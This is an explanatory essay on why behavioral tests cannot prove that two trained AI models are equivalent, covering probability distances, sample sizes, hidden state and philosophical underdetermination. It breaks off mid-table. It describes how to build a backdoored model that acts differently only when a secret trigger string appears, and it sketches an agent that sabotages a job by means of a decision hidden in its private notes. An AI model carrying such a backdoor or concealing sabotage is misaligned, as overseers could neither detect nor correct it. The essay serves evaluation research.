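# Why testing cannot establish that two trained AI models behave identically

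## What it means for two trained models to behave the same

Two AI models are behaviorally equivalent if they respond alike to every possible input. When a company replaces a chatbot with a newer one, users would like to know whether the new one will refuse the same requests and admit the same mistakes. The company's answer rests mostly on tests, which cover only the inputs that somebody tried. If the models agree on every test, they may be alike throughout, or they may differ on some input nobody tried. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

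### Trained models

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program repeatedly feeds it text, measures how well it predicts each next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train it further on example conversations and graded answers to make it an assistant. Once training stops, the weights stay fixed. A trained model is an architecture (the plan of the arithmetic) together with one particular set of weights.

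Two models behave the same if, for any prompt, both give every response with the same probability. The prompt is everything a model receives before it responds: the user's question, the earlier conversation, and any standing instructions from the developer. Software first splits this text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 100,000 entries. The model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary, then software picks one by a weighted draw and adds it to the text, and these steps repeat until the response ends. Because the draw involves chance, one model can respond to the same prompt in different ways, so the definition has to compare probabilities rather than single responses. The context limit is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a limit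 of 1,000,000 for Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released that month.

A chatbot's behavior depends on its safeguards and settings as well as its weights. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as another of its products but fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so the two can respond quite differently to a question about hacking. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Anyone who claims that two models behave the same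 therefore has to say under which settings, instructions and filters.

Two models can behave identically without having identical weights. Glukhov (2026) gives a simple example in *Position*, a paper on what could make two trained models count as the same model. Reordering the units in the middle layer of a small network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves the network's function exactly the same.

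### Tests and access

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines a behavioral test as a finite procedure that interacts with an AI system under a set protocol and bases its result only on observable behavior. Such tests include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behavior.

How much else an evaluator can examine depends on access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes black-box access as the ability to send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes on the way to a response) and the freedom to train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two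 and includes some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Most outside evaluators work at the black-box end, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They also have little time, and Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Successors

Commercial models are available for only a short time. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5, and its *Model deprecations* gives a tentative date of 22 January 2027, sixty days later. For each model it retires, the company recommends a replacement and advises customers to test their applications on the replacement well in advance. One drawback of retiring models, it says, is that users who value a specific model must switch to a new version.

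OpenAI set 23 December 2026 as the date for replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT. TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) quotes users who found the newer models "not even close" in intelligence and nuance. These complaints are weak evidence about the models because they rely on memory and come only from people who chose to post, but they do show that users care about more than benchmark scores when a model is replaced.

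Developers also care whether models behave the same, and some aim for continuity. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behavior the company wants from its models. It applies to all mainline, general-access Claude models, and Anthropic has said that it also uses the document to produce training material for future versions. Successive models are thus trained toward the same description, but Anthropic does not claim that they behave the same. It warns in the constitution that Claude's behavior might not always match the document, and that a given version could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views.

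Developers rarely claim strict equivalence explicitly, but they do make weaker claims that suggest it. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* covers a guide in which Anthropic told developers that prompts written for Opus 5 should still work well on Opus 5.5 without edits. The same guide lists changes, including a lower default effort level and the loss of the option to turn off the model's reasoning. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it described the model's affect, or the emotional tone of its responses, as "similar to previous models". According to Glukhov, developers who routinely retrain a system assume that they have updated it rather than replaced it. He thinks people should have to state the standard they use to judge that.

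### Character

A successor that is more capable than its predecessor cannot be behaviorally equivalent to it, and isn't meant to be, since it should solve problems the old model got wrong. People hope instead that the model's character will carry over, meaning its stable dispositions, such as how readily it refuses, deceives or defers.

A disposition is what a thing would do in certain circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a model's disposition to refuse help with a bioweapon covers requests no user has made and phrasings no tester has thought of. Kaplan uses the word in this sense for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction and shutdown. Two models that have refused every dangerous request so far can still differ in disposition, because one of them would have complied with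 a request it never received.

Testers measure a model's dispositions by sampling situations in which it could show them. To measure whether a model accepts being stopped or modified by the people in charge of it, Kaplan wrote 30 questions, put each in six wordings, and counted the replies in which the model accepted without conditions. Anthropic does something similar on a larger scale, and one of its published model assessments lists "character traits" under an automated behavioral audit. Most of the evidence about character comes from tests.

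Two models can have the same character without behaving identically. They can differ in wording and skill, and an occasional exception doesn't rule out a shared tendency. But whether they have the same character still depends on how they would behave in every situation where the relevant tendencies come into play, and tests cover only some of those situations.

### The number of possible prompts

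A language model with a fixed vocabulary and a context limit has a finite number of possible inputs, although writers on this subject often say that a model has infinitely many untested ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 (10⁵) tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible full-length prompts. Including all the shorter ones raises the total by about one part in 100,000.

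A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per prompt can receive a finite number of prompts, about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. A billion computers, each running a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, would by now have run roughly 4 × 10³⁵ of them, a negligible fraction. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts would remain. A prompt of 1,000 tokens is only a page or two of text. With a limit of a million tokens, the same vocabulary allows about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

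If the number of possible prompts is finite, as it is for a language model with a context limit, a complete test exists in principle, which is to run both models on every prompt and compare the outputs. There is therefore a definite fact about whether two such models are equivalent, even though nobody will ever run the test. Glukhov writes that functional identity is "undetermined, not merely difficult to empirically verify". This may be true of learning systems in general, since some of them take inputs from a continuous range, but it is an overstatement for language models with a context limit.

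The number of possible situations becomes infinite once a model works in an environment without limits. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) connected small neural networks to a grid that grows as needed and trained them to do arithmetic on it, so the numbers to be added can have any length. Discussing earlier networks that did well on long sums, they note that success on finitely many tests leaves open whether a network is exact on arbitrarily long inputs. A language model that works for months as an agent, writing files and reading them back, is in a similar position because nothing bounds the length of the whole interaction. At each step, though, the model still receives one prompt within its context limit. Comparing the models themselves therefore involves only a finite number of prompts, because two models that responded alike to every such prompt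 would also act alike over an interaction of any length, provided the software around them was the same.

Testing alone cannot prove that two models are equivalent. The number of possible prompts is finite, but nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them, so two models that agree on every test anyone could run may still differ on an untested prompt.

### Refuting, supporting, proving

People who argue about this thesis often confuse three claims: that tests can refute equivalence, that they can support it, and that they can prove it.

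Showing that two models behave differently is easier than showing that they behave the same. If responses involve no chance, one prompt that gets two different responses is enough; otherwise, the tester needs repeated runs to tell a real difference from random variation. Such differences are common between a model and its successor. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 made up factual claims slightly more often than Opus 4.8, in the same assessment that found Opus 5 similar to earlier models in affect. If that measurement is sound, the two models are not equivalent, even if they match in other respects.

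Agreement on tests supports equivalence to the extent that models which differed would probably have disagreed somewhere on those tests. Suppose a tester draws 200 prompts at random and two models respond alike to all of them. If the models differed on one prompt in ten, the chance of this result would be 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion, so the tester can dismiss that possibility. If they differed on one prompt in a billion, this result would be almost certain, so it is almost no evidence against that possibility. The reasoning assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones the models will receive in use, and that nobody has planted a difference where the tests won't find it. Santos-Grueiro argues that tests cannot single out one hypothesis about what a system would do elsewhere, but states explicitly that this does not make them uninformative.

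Proving that two models behave identically requires ruling out every possible difference, including a difference on a single prompt. Without trying every prompt, a tester can do this only by assuming something about the models that the tests do not establish.

Some people hear that tests cannot prove equivalence and conclude that tests are worthless. The opposite mistake, concluding from similar scores that two models are equivalent, is more common in practice. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) deals with models that developers have shrunk to make them cheaper to run, then released with a phrase such as "negligible degradation" because the gap in a benchmark score was small. That phrase is a claim of equivalence, and a small gap in a total score is weak evidence for it. Glukhov recommends that evaluators treat similar scores only as a sign that both models are adequate for the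 task.

Researchers take four positions on how to settle whether two models are equivalent. Skeptics say that no finite set of tests can settle it, and Glukhov holds a strong form of this view. Statisticians tend to answer that sampling can settle it within a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as "the same", if the tester declares the tolerance before testing. A third answer, from computer science, is that proof can settle it if enough is known about how the machines are built. For example, *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) works with finite sets of tests that are complete for machines with no more than a stated number of distinguishable internal states. The fourth position, toward which Santos-Grueiro leans, is that inputs and outputs will never be enough and that evaluators need evidence from inside the models.

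## How alike two models must be when their answers are random

Because a language model's answers involve chance, people can mean different things when they say that two models behave the same. Most of these meanings fall into seven grades, from strictest to loosest: the same output under the same random seed, the same probability of every response, nearly the same probabilities on every prompt, nearly the same probabilities on average across prompts, the same most likely answer, the same benchmark score, and the same judged character.

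### Identical outputs and identical probabilities

Two models meet the strictest grade if they produce the same output whenever they get the same prompt and the same random seed. A seed is a number from which software generates its random draws, and the same seed always gives the same draws. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes how most modern serving software adds a random amount to the score the model gives each token, then outputs the token with the highest total. Because the seed fixes the random amounts, two honest runs of one model should pick the same tokens, and in the paper's experiments more than 98% of tokens matched.

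The remaining tokens differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of addition. That order varies with the type of chip and the number of other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one prompt to the same Qwen model 1,000 times, with the random draw switched off, and got 80 different outputs. A model can therefore fail this grade when compared with itself. The grade helps a customer check that a company is running the model it advertises, but it is too strict for comparing one model with another.

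Behavioral equivalence, the next grade down, requires two models to have the same probability of giving each response to each prompt. Two models can meet this grade and still fail the same-seed grade. For example, two programs might serve the same weights but choose tokens differently. One adds random amounts to the scores, as above. The other divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, each as wide as one token's probability, and picks the token whose slice contains a single random number. Both pick each token with the right probability, but with the same seed they will often pick different tokens.

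### Total variation distance

A looser grade allows small differences in probability, which total variation distance can measure. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two models give to each possible response. It runs from 0, for identical probabilities, to 1, for models with no possible response in common.

Suppose two models face a question with two possible answers. Model A answers yes with probability 0.700 and no with probability 0.300. Model B answers yes with probability 0.701 and no with probability 0.299. The distance is ½ × (|0.700 − 0.701| + |0.300 − 0.299|) = ½ × (0.001 + 0.001) = 0.001. With two answers, the distance is the gap between the models' probabilities of yes.

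Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, give two ways to interpret this distance. The first is how often the models would disagree if both used the same random draw, arranged so that they agree as often as possible. If A answers yes when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.700 and B does so when it falls below 0.701, they disagree only when the number lands in between, once in a thousand draws. The second is how well someone could guess which model gave a single answer. With a distance of 0.001, the best possible guesser is right 50.05% of the time.

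Two models meet the third grade if their distance is at most some small number, say 0.01, on every prompt. Models A and B would pass on this question, although they fail exact equality. Price and colleagues point out that a small distance also limits how much the two models' results can differ on any evaluation. If the distance on a question is 0.01, the models' success rates on it differ by at most one percentage point, however the answers are marked right or wrong.

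### Averages, top answers and scores

Two models meet the fourth grade if the distance between them is small on average over a test distribution, the rule by which a tester draws prompts. They can still differ greatly on rare prompts. If two models are identical except on one prompt in 10,000, where their responses have nothing in common, the average distance is only 0.0001. The distance on that one prompt is 1, the largest possible, so the pair fails the every-prompt grade. The average also depends on the choice of prompts, so a claim at this grade means little unless the tester says where the prompts came from.

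The fifth grade requires only that both models have the same most likely answer. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, call this top-1 equivalence for networks that sort inputs into classes, and aim to prove it over a whole set of inputs. Two models that answer yes with probabilities 0.51 and 0.99 meet this grade, although the distance between them is 0.48. A small distance does not guarantee that models meet the grade, however. Models that answer yes with probabilities 0.501 and 0.499 are only 0.002 apart, but their most likely answers differ.

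For longer responses, "the most likely answer" could mean the response built from the most likely token at each step or the most likely whole response. Suppose a model starts with "Perhaps" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly between two continuations, and starts with "No" 40% of the time and always continues the same way. The most likely first token is "Perhaps", but the most likely whole response starts with "No", because each "Perhaps" response has only a 30% chance. Evaluators usually avoid this ambiguity by setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, to zero, so that the software takes the highest-scoring token at each step. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) observe in *Model Equality Testing* that this checks only the most likely tokens, whereas users often get randomly drawn ones. Karvonen and colleagues add that a dishonest provider could run the advertised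 model when the temperature is zero and a cheaper one otherwise.

Two models meet the sixth grade if they get the same benchmark score. On a test where the right answer is always yes, one model might answer yes 70% of the time on every question, while another always answers yes on 70% of the questions and always answers no on the rest. Both average 70%, but the average distance between their answer distributions is 0.42. Gao and colleagues found a real case when they compared two versions of the open model Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems. The version sold by the company Perplexity and a heavily compressed version got similar scores because both failed most of the problems, Perplexity's by writing incorrect code and the compressed one by writing nonsense.

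Two models meet the loosest grade if a judge, who may be a person or another model, reads their responses and rates their dispositions alike. Anthropic made a claim of this kind when it said that the affect of Claude Opus 5 is similar to that of earlier models. A successor that refuses the same requests as its predecessor but solves more math problems fails the score grade and may pass this one. Two models with equal math scores can also have very different characters. This grade is the loosest only because it leaves out more of what the models do.

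### Telling 0.700 from 0.701

Suppose model A answers yes to a question 70% of the time and model B 70.1% of the time. A tester can ask the question as often as they like but sees only the answers. With 1,000 answers from each model, the tester should expect about 700 yeses from A and 701 from B. But chance typically moves the difference between the two counts by about 20, so the tester can't reliably detect an expected difference of one from this many answers.

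The number of answers the tester needs depends on how reliable the test has to be. A common choice is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. Such a test checks for a gap in either direction, reports a difference between identical models 5% of the time, and detects a real gap of the stated size 80% of the time.

An answer that is yes with probability p has variance p × (1 − p), which is 0.2100 for A and 0.2096 for B, or 0.4196 together. With n answers from each model, the standard deviation of the observed gap is √(0.4196/n). The observed gap is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard deviations beyond that threshold, or 2.80 in all. The true gap is 0.001, so 0.001 = 2.80 × √(0.4196/n), which gives n = 2.80² × 0.4196 / 0.001², or about 3.3 million answers from each model.

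| Model A answers yes | Model B answers yes | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.700 | 0.800 | about 290 |
| 0.700 | 0.710 | about 33,000 |
| 0.700 | 0.701 | about 3.3 million |
| 0.700 | 0.7001 | about 330 million |

Each time the gap between two models' probabilities of giving an answer shrinks by a factor of ten, a tester needs about a hundred times as many answers to detect it. No number of answers can therefore prove that the gap is zero, even for a single prompt with two possible answers. If a tester collects 3.3 million answers from each model and finds no difference, the true probabilities could still be 0.700 and 0.7001. The test would detect that gap only about 6% of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm about identical models. Testing can show that the gap is probably smaller than some limit, and collecting more answers lowers that limit.

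A tester who can see the probabilities themselves needs far fewer queries. Without rounding errors, one query to each model would be enough to tell 0.700 from 0.701. In practice, the same rounding that disturbs seeded runs makes the reported probabilities vary. Price and colleagues measured this variation in one serving program. Under one way of grouping requests, it was about 1.9% of the reported value. For a probability of 0.700 that is about 0.013, or thirteen times the gap between the models, so the tester would have to average a few thousand queries to each model. That is still only about a thousandth of the 3.3 million needed when the tester sees only the answers. Under another grouping, the variation was only about 0.03%, and a handful of queries would be enough.

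A tester who sees token probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of any particular response. But there are far too many possible longer responses to check them all, so the tester still has to sample some and estimate the distance from those. On an artificial example, Price and colleagues needed roughly 600 times as many queries to reach the same accuracy using only samples as when they could see the probabilities.

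Using the same random seed for both models also makes a difference easier to detect. If both programs turn the same random draw into an answer in the same way, and rounding causes no errors, models A and B disagree once in a thousand draws, while identical models never disagree. About 1,600 draws give an 80% chance of seeing a disagreement, and a single one shows that the models differ. This test is possible only if the provider lets customers set the seed.

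### Long responses and conversations

Small differences per token can add up to a large difference over a whole response. Suppose the next-token probabilities of two models are at most 0.001 apart in total variation, whatever text has come before. To bound the distance between their distributions of 500-token responses, consider a series of ways to generate a response. In the first, model B generates all 500 tokens. In the second, model A generates the first token and B generates the other 499. In the third, A generates the first two, and so on until A generates all 500. Each method differs from the next only in which model generates a single token, so their response distributions are at most 0.001 apart. Getting from all B to all A takes 500 steps, so the two models' response distributions are at most 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 apart. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*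 (2026) uses this argument to bound the error of a method for generating text under a constraint.

Two models that share their random draws agree on all 500 tokens with a probability of at least 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. This gives a slightly tighter limit on the distance, which is at most 0.39. The limit rises to 0.63 after 1,000 tokens and to 0.99 after 5,000, where it is no longer useful.

The kind of difference between two models determines how close the real distance comes to the limit. If at each token one model has a 0.001 chance of using a word that the other never uses, the distance after 500 tokens is 0.39, because anyone who sees that word knows which model wrote it. If two models instead give 500 independent yes-or-no answers, with probabilities 0.700 and 0.701, the distance between the whole lists is only about 0.02, because ordinary variation hides most of the small differences.

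Price and colleagues measured the distance between two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, running identical weights of a small Qwen model. For a story about a robot learning to paint, the distance was 0.586 at 500 tokens and grew with length. For a coding task it was 0.37, probably because the next token in code is usually easier to predict. About half of the distance for the story came from responses containing a token that one program had left out of the 20 candidates it considered at that point. The distance fell to 0.45 when both programs considered 100 candidates and rose to 0.86 when they considered only 5. A distance between two models therefore means little unless the response length and settings are also reported.

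If one model asks the user a follow-up question and the other doesn't, the user's next message will differ, and the two models will then be responding to different prompts. Similarly, an agent that deletes a file can't take a next step that needs the file. Comparing single responses misses these effects unless the comparison includes every prompt that the conversation could lead to.

### Systems with hidden state

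Computer scientists have several definitions of when two systems that act step by step count as the same, and *Revisiting Trace and Testing Equivalences for Nondeterministic and Probabilistic Processes* (2014) sets out the main ones. Two systems are trace equivalent if they perform the same sequences of actions. They are bisimilar if they also behave the same way after each action, and after the next, and so on. For systems that involve chance, trace equivalence means that every sequence has the same probability in both. Bisimilarity is stricter, as *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2024) notes, because bisimilar systems are always trace equivalent but not the other way round.

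Suppose a user asks two assistants to think of a number from one to ten and reveal it later. Both reply "Ready". The first has already picked a number at random and written it in a private notes file, which it reads from when the user asks for the number. The second keeps no notes and picks a number at random only when the user asks for it. Every possible conversation has the same probability with both, so they are trace equivalent. But suppose a tester saves each assistant's complete state, including any notes, just after "Ready" and runs the rest of the conversation from that state a hundred times. The first assistant gives the same number every time and the second gives a mixture, so they are not bisimilar.

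This difference disappears for a language model without private notes, because its only state is the text so far, which the tester can read. If two such models give every response the same probability, they must also have the same next-token probabilities after any text they could produce. *The SL synchronous language, revisited* similarly proves that trace equivalence and bisimulation coincide for programs in a deterministic language.

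Agents often have notes, saved memories or reasoning that the user cannot see. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of deciding, at the start of a job, to sabotage it, and writes its decision in its notes. Another has the same chance but decides at the last step. Complete transcripts of their visible actions would look alike. But if a supervisor catches a sabotage and restarts the job from a saved midpoint, the first agent will sabotage it again, while the second will do so only 1% of the time. To compare such agents, a tester needs to save and restore their hidden state, or at least read it.

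These notions also have approximate versions. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) discusses a distance based on bisimilarity that sets an upper limit on the total variation distance between whole sequences of actions. The limit isn't tight, so two systems can be far apart by this measure and still produce almost the same conversations. Efficient methods can check both kinds of equivalence, but their running time depends on the number of states. A language model has a state for every possible prompt, which is far too many for these methods unless we know more about its structure.

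### How much sameness character needs

Full equivalence is a stricter standard than what most people mean by sameness of character. Moving the Qwen weights from vLLM to SGLang produced a distance of 0.586 on one story. Price and colleagues didn't measure honesty or willingness to refuse dangerous requests, but there is no obvious reason to think the move reduced either. If sameness of character required the same probability for every sentence, a server upgrade could change a model's character.

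Under a looser standard, a tester can ignore wording by sorting responses into a few categories, such as refusing and complying, and comparing the probabilities of the categories. Sorting never increases the total variation distance. If two models refuse a request every time but never in the same words, the distance between their responses is 1 and the distance between their categories is 0. By this standard, two models have the same character if they refuse, deceive or defer about equally often, however they phrase it.

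One objection is that rare acts can matter a great deal. If one model never helps with a bioweapon and another helps once in 10,000 requests, their probabilities of helping differ by only 0.0001, which is within any ordinary margin. Over a million such requests, the second model would help about 100 times. Small probabilities also add up over long tasks. An agent with a 0.001 chance of exceeding its authority at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps. A margin that is reasonable for tone or humor may be far too wide for these acts.

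Comparing models by category also misses any difference that the chosen categories don't cover. A judge who sorts responses into refusals and compliance will not notice that a new model has started to flatter users. Even a well-chosen category can miss a difference if the models are tested under the wrong settings. Bad advice from Kaplan's medical models, for example, showed up only when their reasoning was turned off. Defenders of full equivalence can argue that it is the only grade that doesn't depend on someone's choice of what to look for.

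That is a real advantage, but it does not justify a standard that one set of weights can fail when its owner changes the serving software. A tester can answer the objections with better categories and a stricter margin for serious acts, without requiring the same probability for every sentence. A small average distance is not enough, because two models could still differ completely on the few prompts where character matters most. To have the same character, they must give each category of answer with about the same probability, within a margin suited to the harm, on every prompt where the disposition could show itself.

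## The case that no finite set of tests can establish equivalence

Skeptics about testing argue that for any model M, it is easy to build a second model, M*, that responds exactly as M does unless the prompt contains a particular string of 40 randomly chosen letters and digits. When the string is present, M* does something else, such as complying with a request that M would refuse. A tester who never types the string will see no difference between the two models, however long the testing goes on.

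### Building M*

The easiest way to build M* is to put a short program in front of M. The program searches each prompt for the string. If the string is missing, the program passes the prompt to M. Otherwise, it returns its own response.

Someone could object that this is a model plus a program, not a model with different weights. But a network can do the same search with some extra units. A typical unit adds up its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Suppose a unit has 40 inputs, each equal to 1 if the character in a certain position matches the string and 0 if it doesn't, and the constant is −39. If all 40 characters match, the total is 40 − 39 = 1. If even one is wrong, the total is zero or less and the unit outputs exactly zero. Copies of the unit can watch every position in the prompt, and a positive output can raise the score of the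 first token of some other response. On prompts without the string these units add nothing, so every score in M* equals the corresponding score in M. (Language models read tokens, so the builder would need a version of the unit for each way of splitting the string into tokens.)

The argument against testing then goes as follows.

1. Choose any set of test prompts that people could actually run, and call it T.
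2. Some 40-character string appears nowhere in T. With 62 letters and digits to choose from, counting capitals separately, there are 62⁴⁰ such strings, or about 5 × 10⁷¹. A set of prompts with N characters in total contains at most N of them, and nobody could run a set with anywhere near 5 × 10⁷¹ characters.
3. Let M* respond as M does on every prompt without that string, and differently on prompts with it.
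4. On every prompt in T, the two models give every response with the same probability. If their scores or ratings on T differ, the difference is due to chance.
5. M* is not behaviorally equivalent to M, because they differ on prompts that contain the string.
6. M is behaviorally equivalent to an exact copy of itself. A pair of equivalent models and a pair of different ones can therefore both pass T, so passing T does not establish equivalence.

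The argument covers every set of tests that anyone could run, but not a test of every possible prompt, which would include the string.

Choosing the prompts cleverly doesn't help, because M* responds as M would until a prompt contains the string, so its responses give no clue about which prompts to try next. If the builder picks the string at random and the tester runs a billion prompts of 10,000 characters each, the chance that the string turns up is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹.

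A tester who learns the string can expose M* with one prompt. But adding that prompt to the test set rules out only this M*, and by step 2 there is another string that the enlarged set doesn't contain. For every feasible test set, some model passes undetected, although no single M* passes every test set.

Programmers have long known about this limit. Edward Moore proved a related result about simple machines in 1956, and around 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A bug is a departure from a program's specification, meaning what the program is supposed to do. In a comparison of two models, M serves as the specification, and the string in M* is a bug that the tests missed.

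### Possible models and trained models

Glukhov applies the same reasoning to machine learning. He writes that testing two systems input by input can show that they differ but cannot establish that they are equivalent. He worries about a case much like M*, in which someone modifies a system so that it passes all the tests but does something new, perhaps hostile, on a particular input. He concludes that buyers in high-security settings who need a guarantee can't get it from behavioral tests alone, however many they run.

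Glukhov appeals to the universal approximation theorem to support the claim that systems can agree on all the tested data and differ elsewhere. According to this theorem, proved in the late 1980s, a network with a single middle layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy, provided the layer has enough units.

The functions 2x and 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both give 2, 4 and 6 at x = 1, 2 and 3, because the extra term is zero at each of these points. At x = 4 the first gives 8 and the second gives 14. By the theorem, each function has a network that approximates it very closely, so there are two networks that almost agree at all three tested points and clearly disagree at x = 4. An extra term of this kind exists for any finite list of tested points.

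The theorem is weaker support than Glukhov suggests. It guarantees only that the networks almost agree on the tested points, and they may need many more units than the models under comparison have. More importantly, it shows that differing networks exist, but not whether training would produce them. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to fit data, and it might produce such a network often or practically never. The existence of M* also does not show whether training would produce it, since somebody has to build M* on purpose.

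This gap doesn't weaken the argument that tests cannot prove equivalence, because a proof has to exclude every possible counterexample, however contrived. But it matters a great deal when judging whether two particular models are likely to differ, because the existence of M* is almost no evidence about that.

A language model with a context limit is fully testable in principle, so full testability does not separate trained models from conventional software, as Glukhov claims it does. In practice, nobody tests a large program on every input, and Dijkstra was talking about conventional software. The difference is that a programmer can write down what a program should do and then try to prove that it does it, whereas nobody has written down what a chatbot should do on every prompt.

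Glukhov accepts that people have to name, track and compare models, and notes that the European Union's AI Act requires "identification and traceability of the AI system". He asks anyone who calls two models the same to state their criterion. For a claim about behavior, they should name the region of inputs and the tolerance. For a claim about internal structure, they should say which differences in the weights don't count. For a claim about the training process, they should say when two training runs count as producing the same system. By these criteria, a compressed copy of a model can be the same in behavior but different in structure, and M and M* can behave the same on ordinary customer-service questions without behaving the same on all prompts.

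### Which pattern to project

In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman devised a puzzle that makes it surprisingly hard to dismiss M* for being odd. Most people's first reaction is that M* is a cheat, since no sensible person would consider such a hypothesis.

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements predict different colors for emeralds not examined before t. No emerald has to change color, because whether an emerald is grue depends partly on when it is examined.

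The tester comparing two models is in the same position. Each observation shows that the new model responded to some prompt as M does. These observations fit both "responds as M does on every prompt" and "responds as M does on every prompt without the string, and differently on the rest". Another thousand matching responses to prompts without the string would still fit both patterns.

"Grue" isn't more artificial than "green" just because its definition mentions a time. Suppose "bleen" applies to things examined before t if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen, so to them "green" would be the artificial word whose definition mentions a time.

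Observations alone do not determine which pattern to extend to unobserved cases, so the tester has to choose one. Goodman (1984) argues that a valid induction needs "right categorization" as well as the right formal relationship between its sentences. He says categories are neither true nor false, but an induction that uses the wrong ones is invalid even if its conclusion is true.

### Whether any fact settles the rule

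In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke described a puzzle he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* notes that Kripke drew analogies with Goodman. However, Kripke's question is different from Goodman's.

Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, has to work out 68 + 57, and answers 125. A "bizarre" skeptic asks how they know that the answer isn't 5. Perhaps by "+" they have always meant a function called quus, which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are less than 57 and 5 otherwise. Every sum they have ever done fits quus as well as plus. They might reply that they are applying the same rule as before. Kripke answers, in a passage Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that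 in the past they gave themselves "only a finite number of examples" of that rule.

Some readers take this as a problem about testing. *indubitability (or "certainty")*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, describes someone who has "passed our tests" on finitely many sums and may still not have grasped the rule that everyone else means by "+". On this reading, the quus example makes the same point as the M* example, with a person in place of the model.

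According to *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, most commentators regard the questions about knowledge as a "dramatic device". On this stronger reading, the skeptic allows the person ideal access to all the relevant facts and claims that none of them makes it true that the person meant plus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* describes this as a challenge to the idea that there are facts about meaning at all. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that there are no such facts but tries to show that ordinary talk about meaning is still legitimate.

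The case against testing depends only on Goodman's doubt about the evidence, not on Kripke's doubt about the facts. A model's weights fix the probability of every response to every prompt, including prompts with the string. So there is a fact about whether the model is M or M*, and tests can fail to reveal it.

Kripke's doubt matters when someone asks which rule a model follows, beyond what it would output. Suppose a model adds five-digit numbers correctly but gets thirty-digit numbers wrong. Its weights determine what it will output for any two numbers that fit in a prompt, but they may not settle whether it is adding and making mistakes or correctly computing some other function. Saying that a successor "has the same values" as its predecessor is a claim about the rules it follows as well as its outputs.

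### Addition in language models

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's challenge to the evaluation of language models, with the training data in place of the sums that a person has already done. A model's success on new examples, even unusually hard ones, doesn't show that it has learned the rule for the rest. The paper adds that some benchmarks meant to test unfamiliar inputs may be too close to the training data to do so.

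They illustrate the point with addition, because how it extends to longer numbers is not in dispute. They trained six small language models on 50,000 sums each, with numbers up to a fixed length, then tested them on longer numbers. They also trained versions with extra help. In the two models below, the helped version received each number in a special numerical form as well as in ordinary text, and its training rewarded it for tracking features such as digit positions.

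| Model (longest numbers in training) | Version | Within training length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
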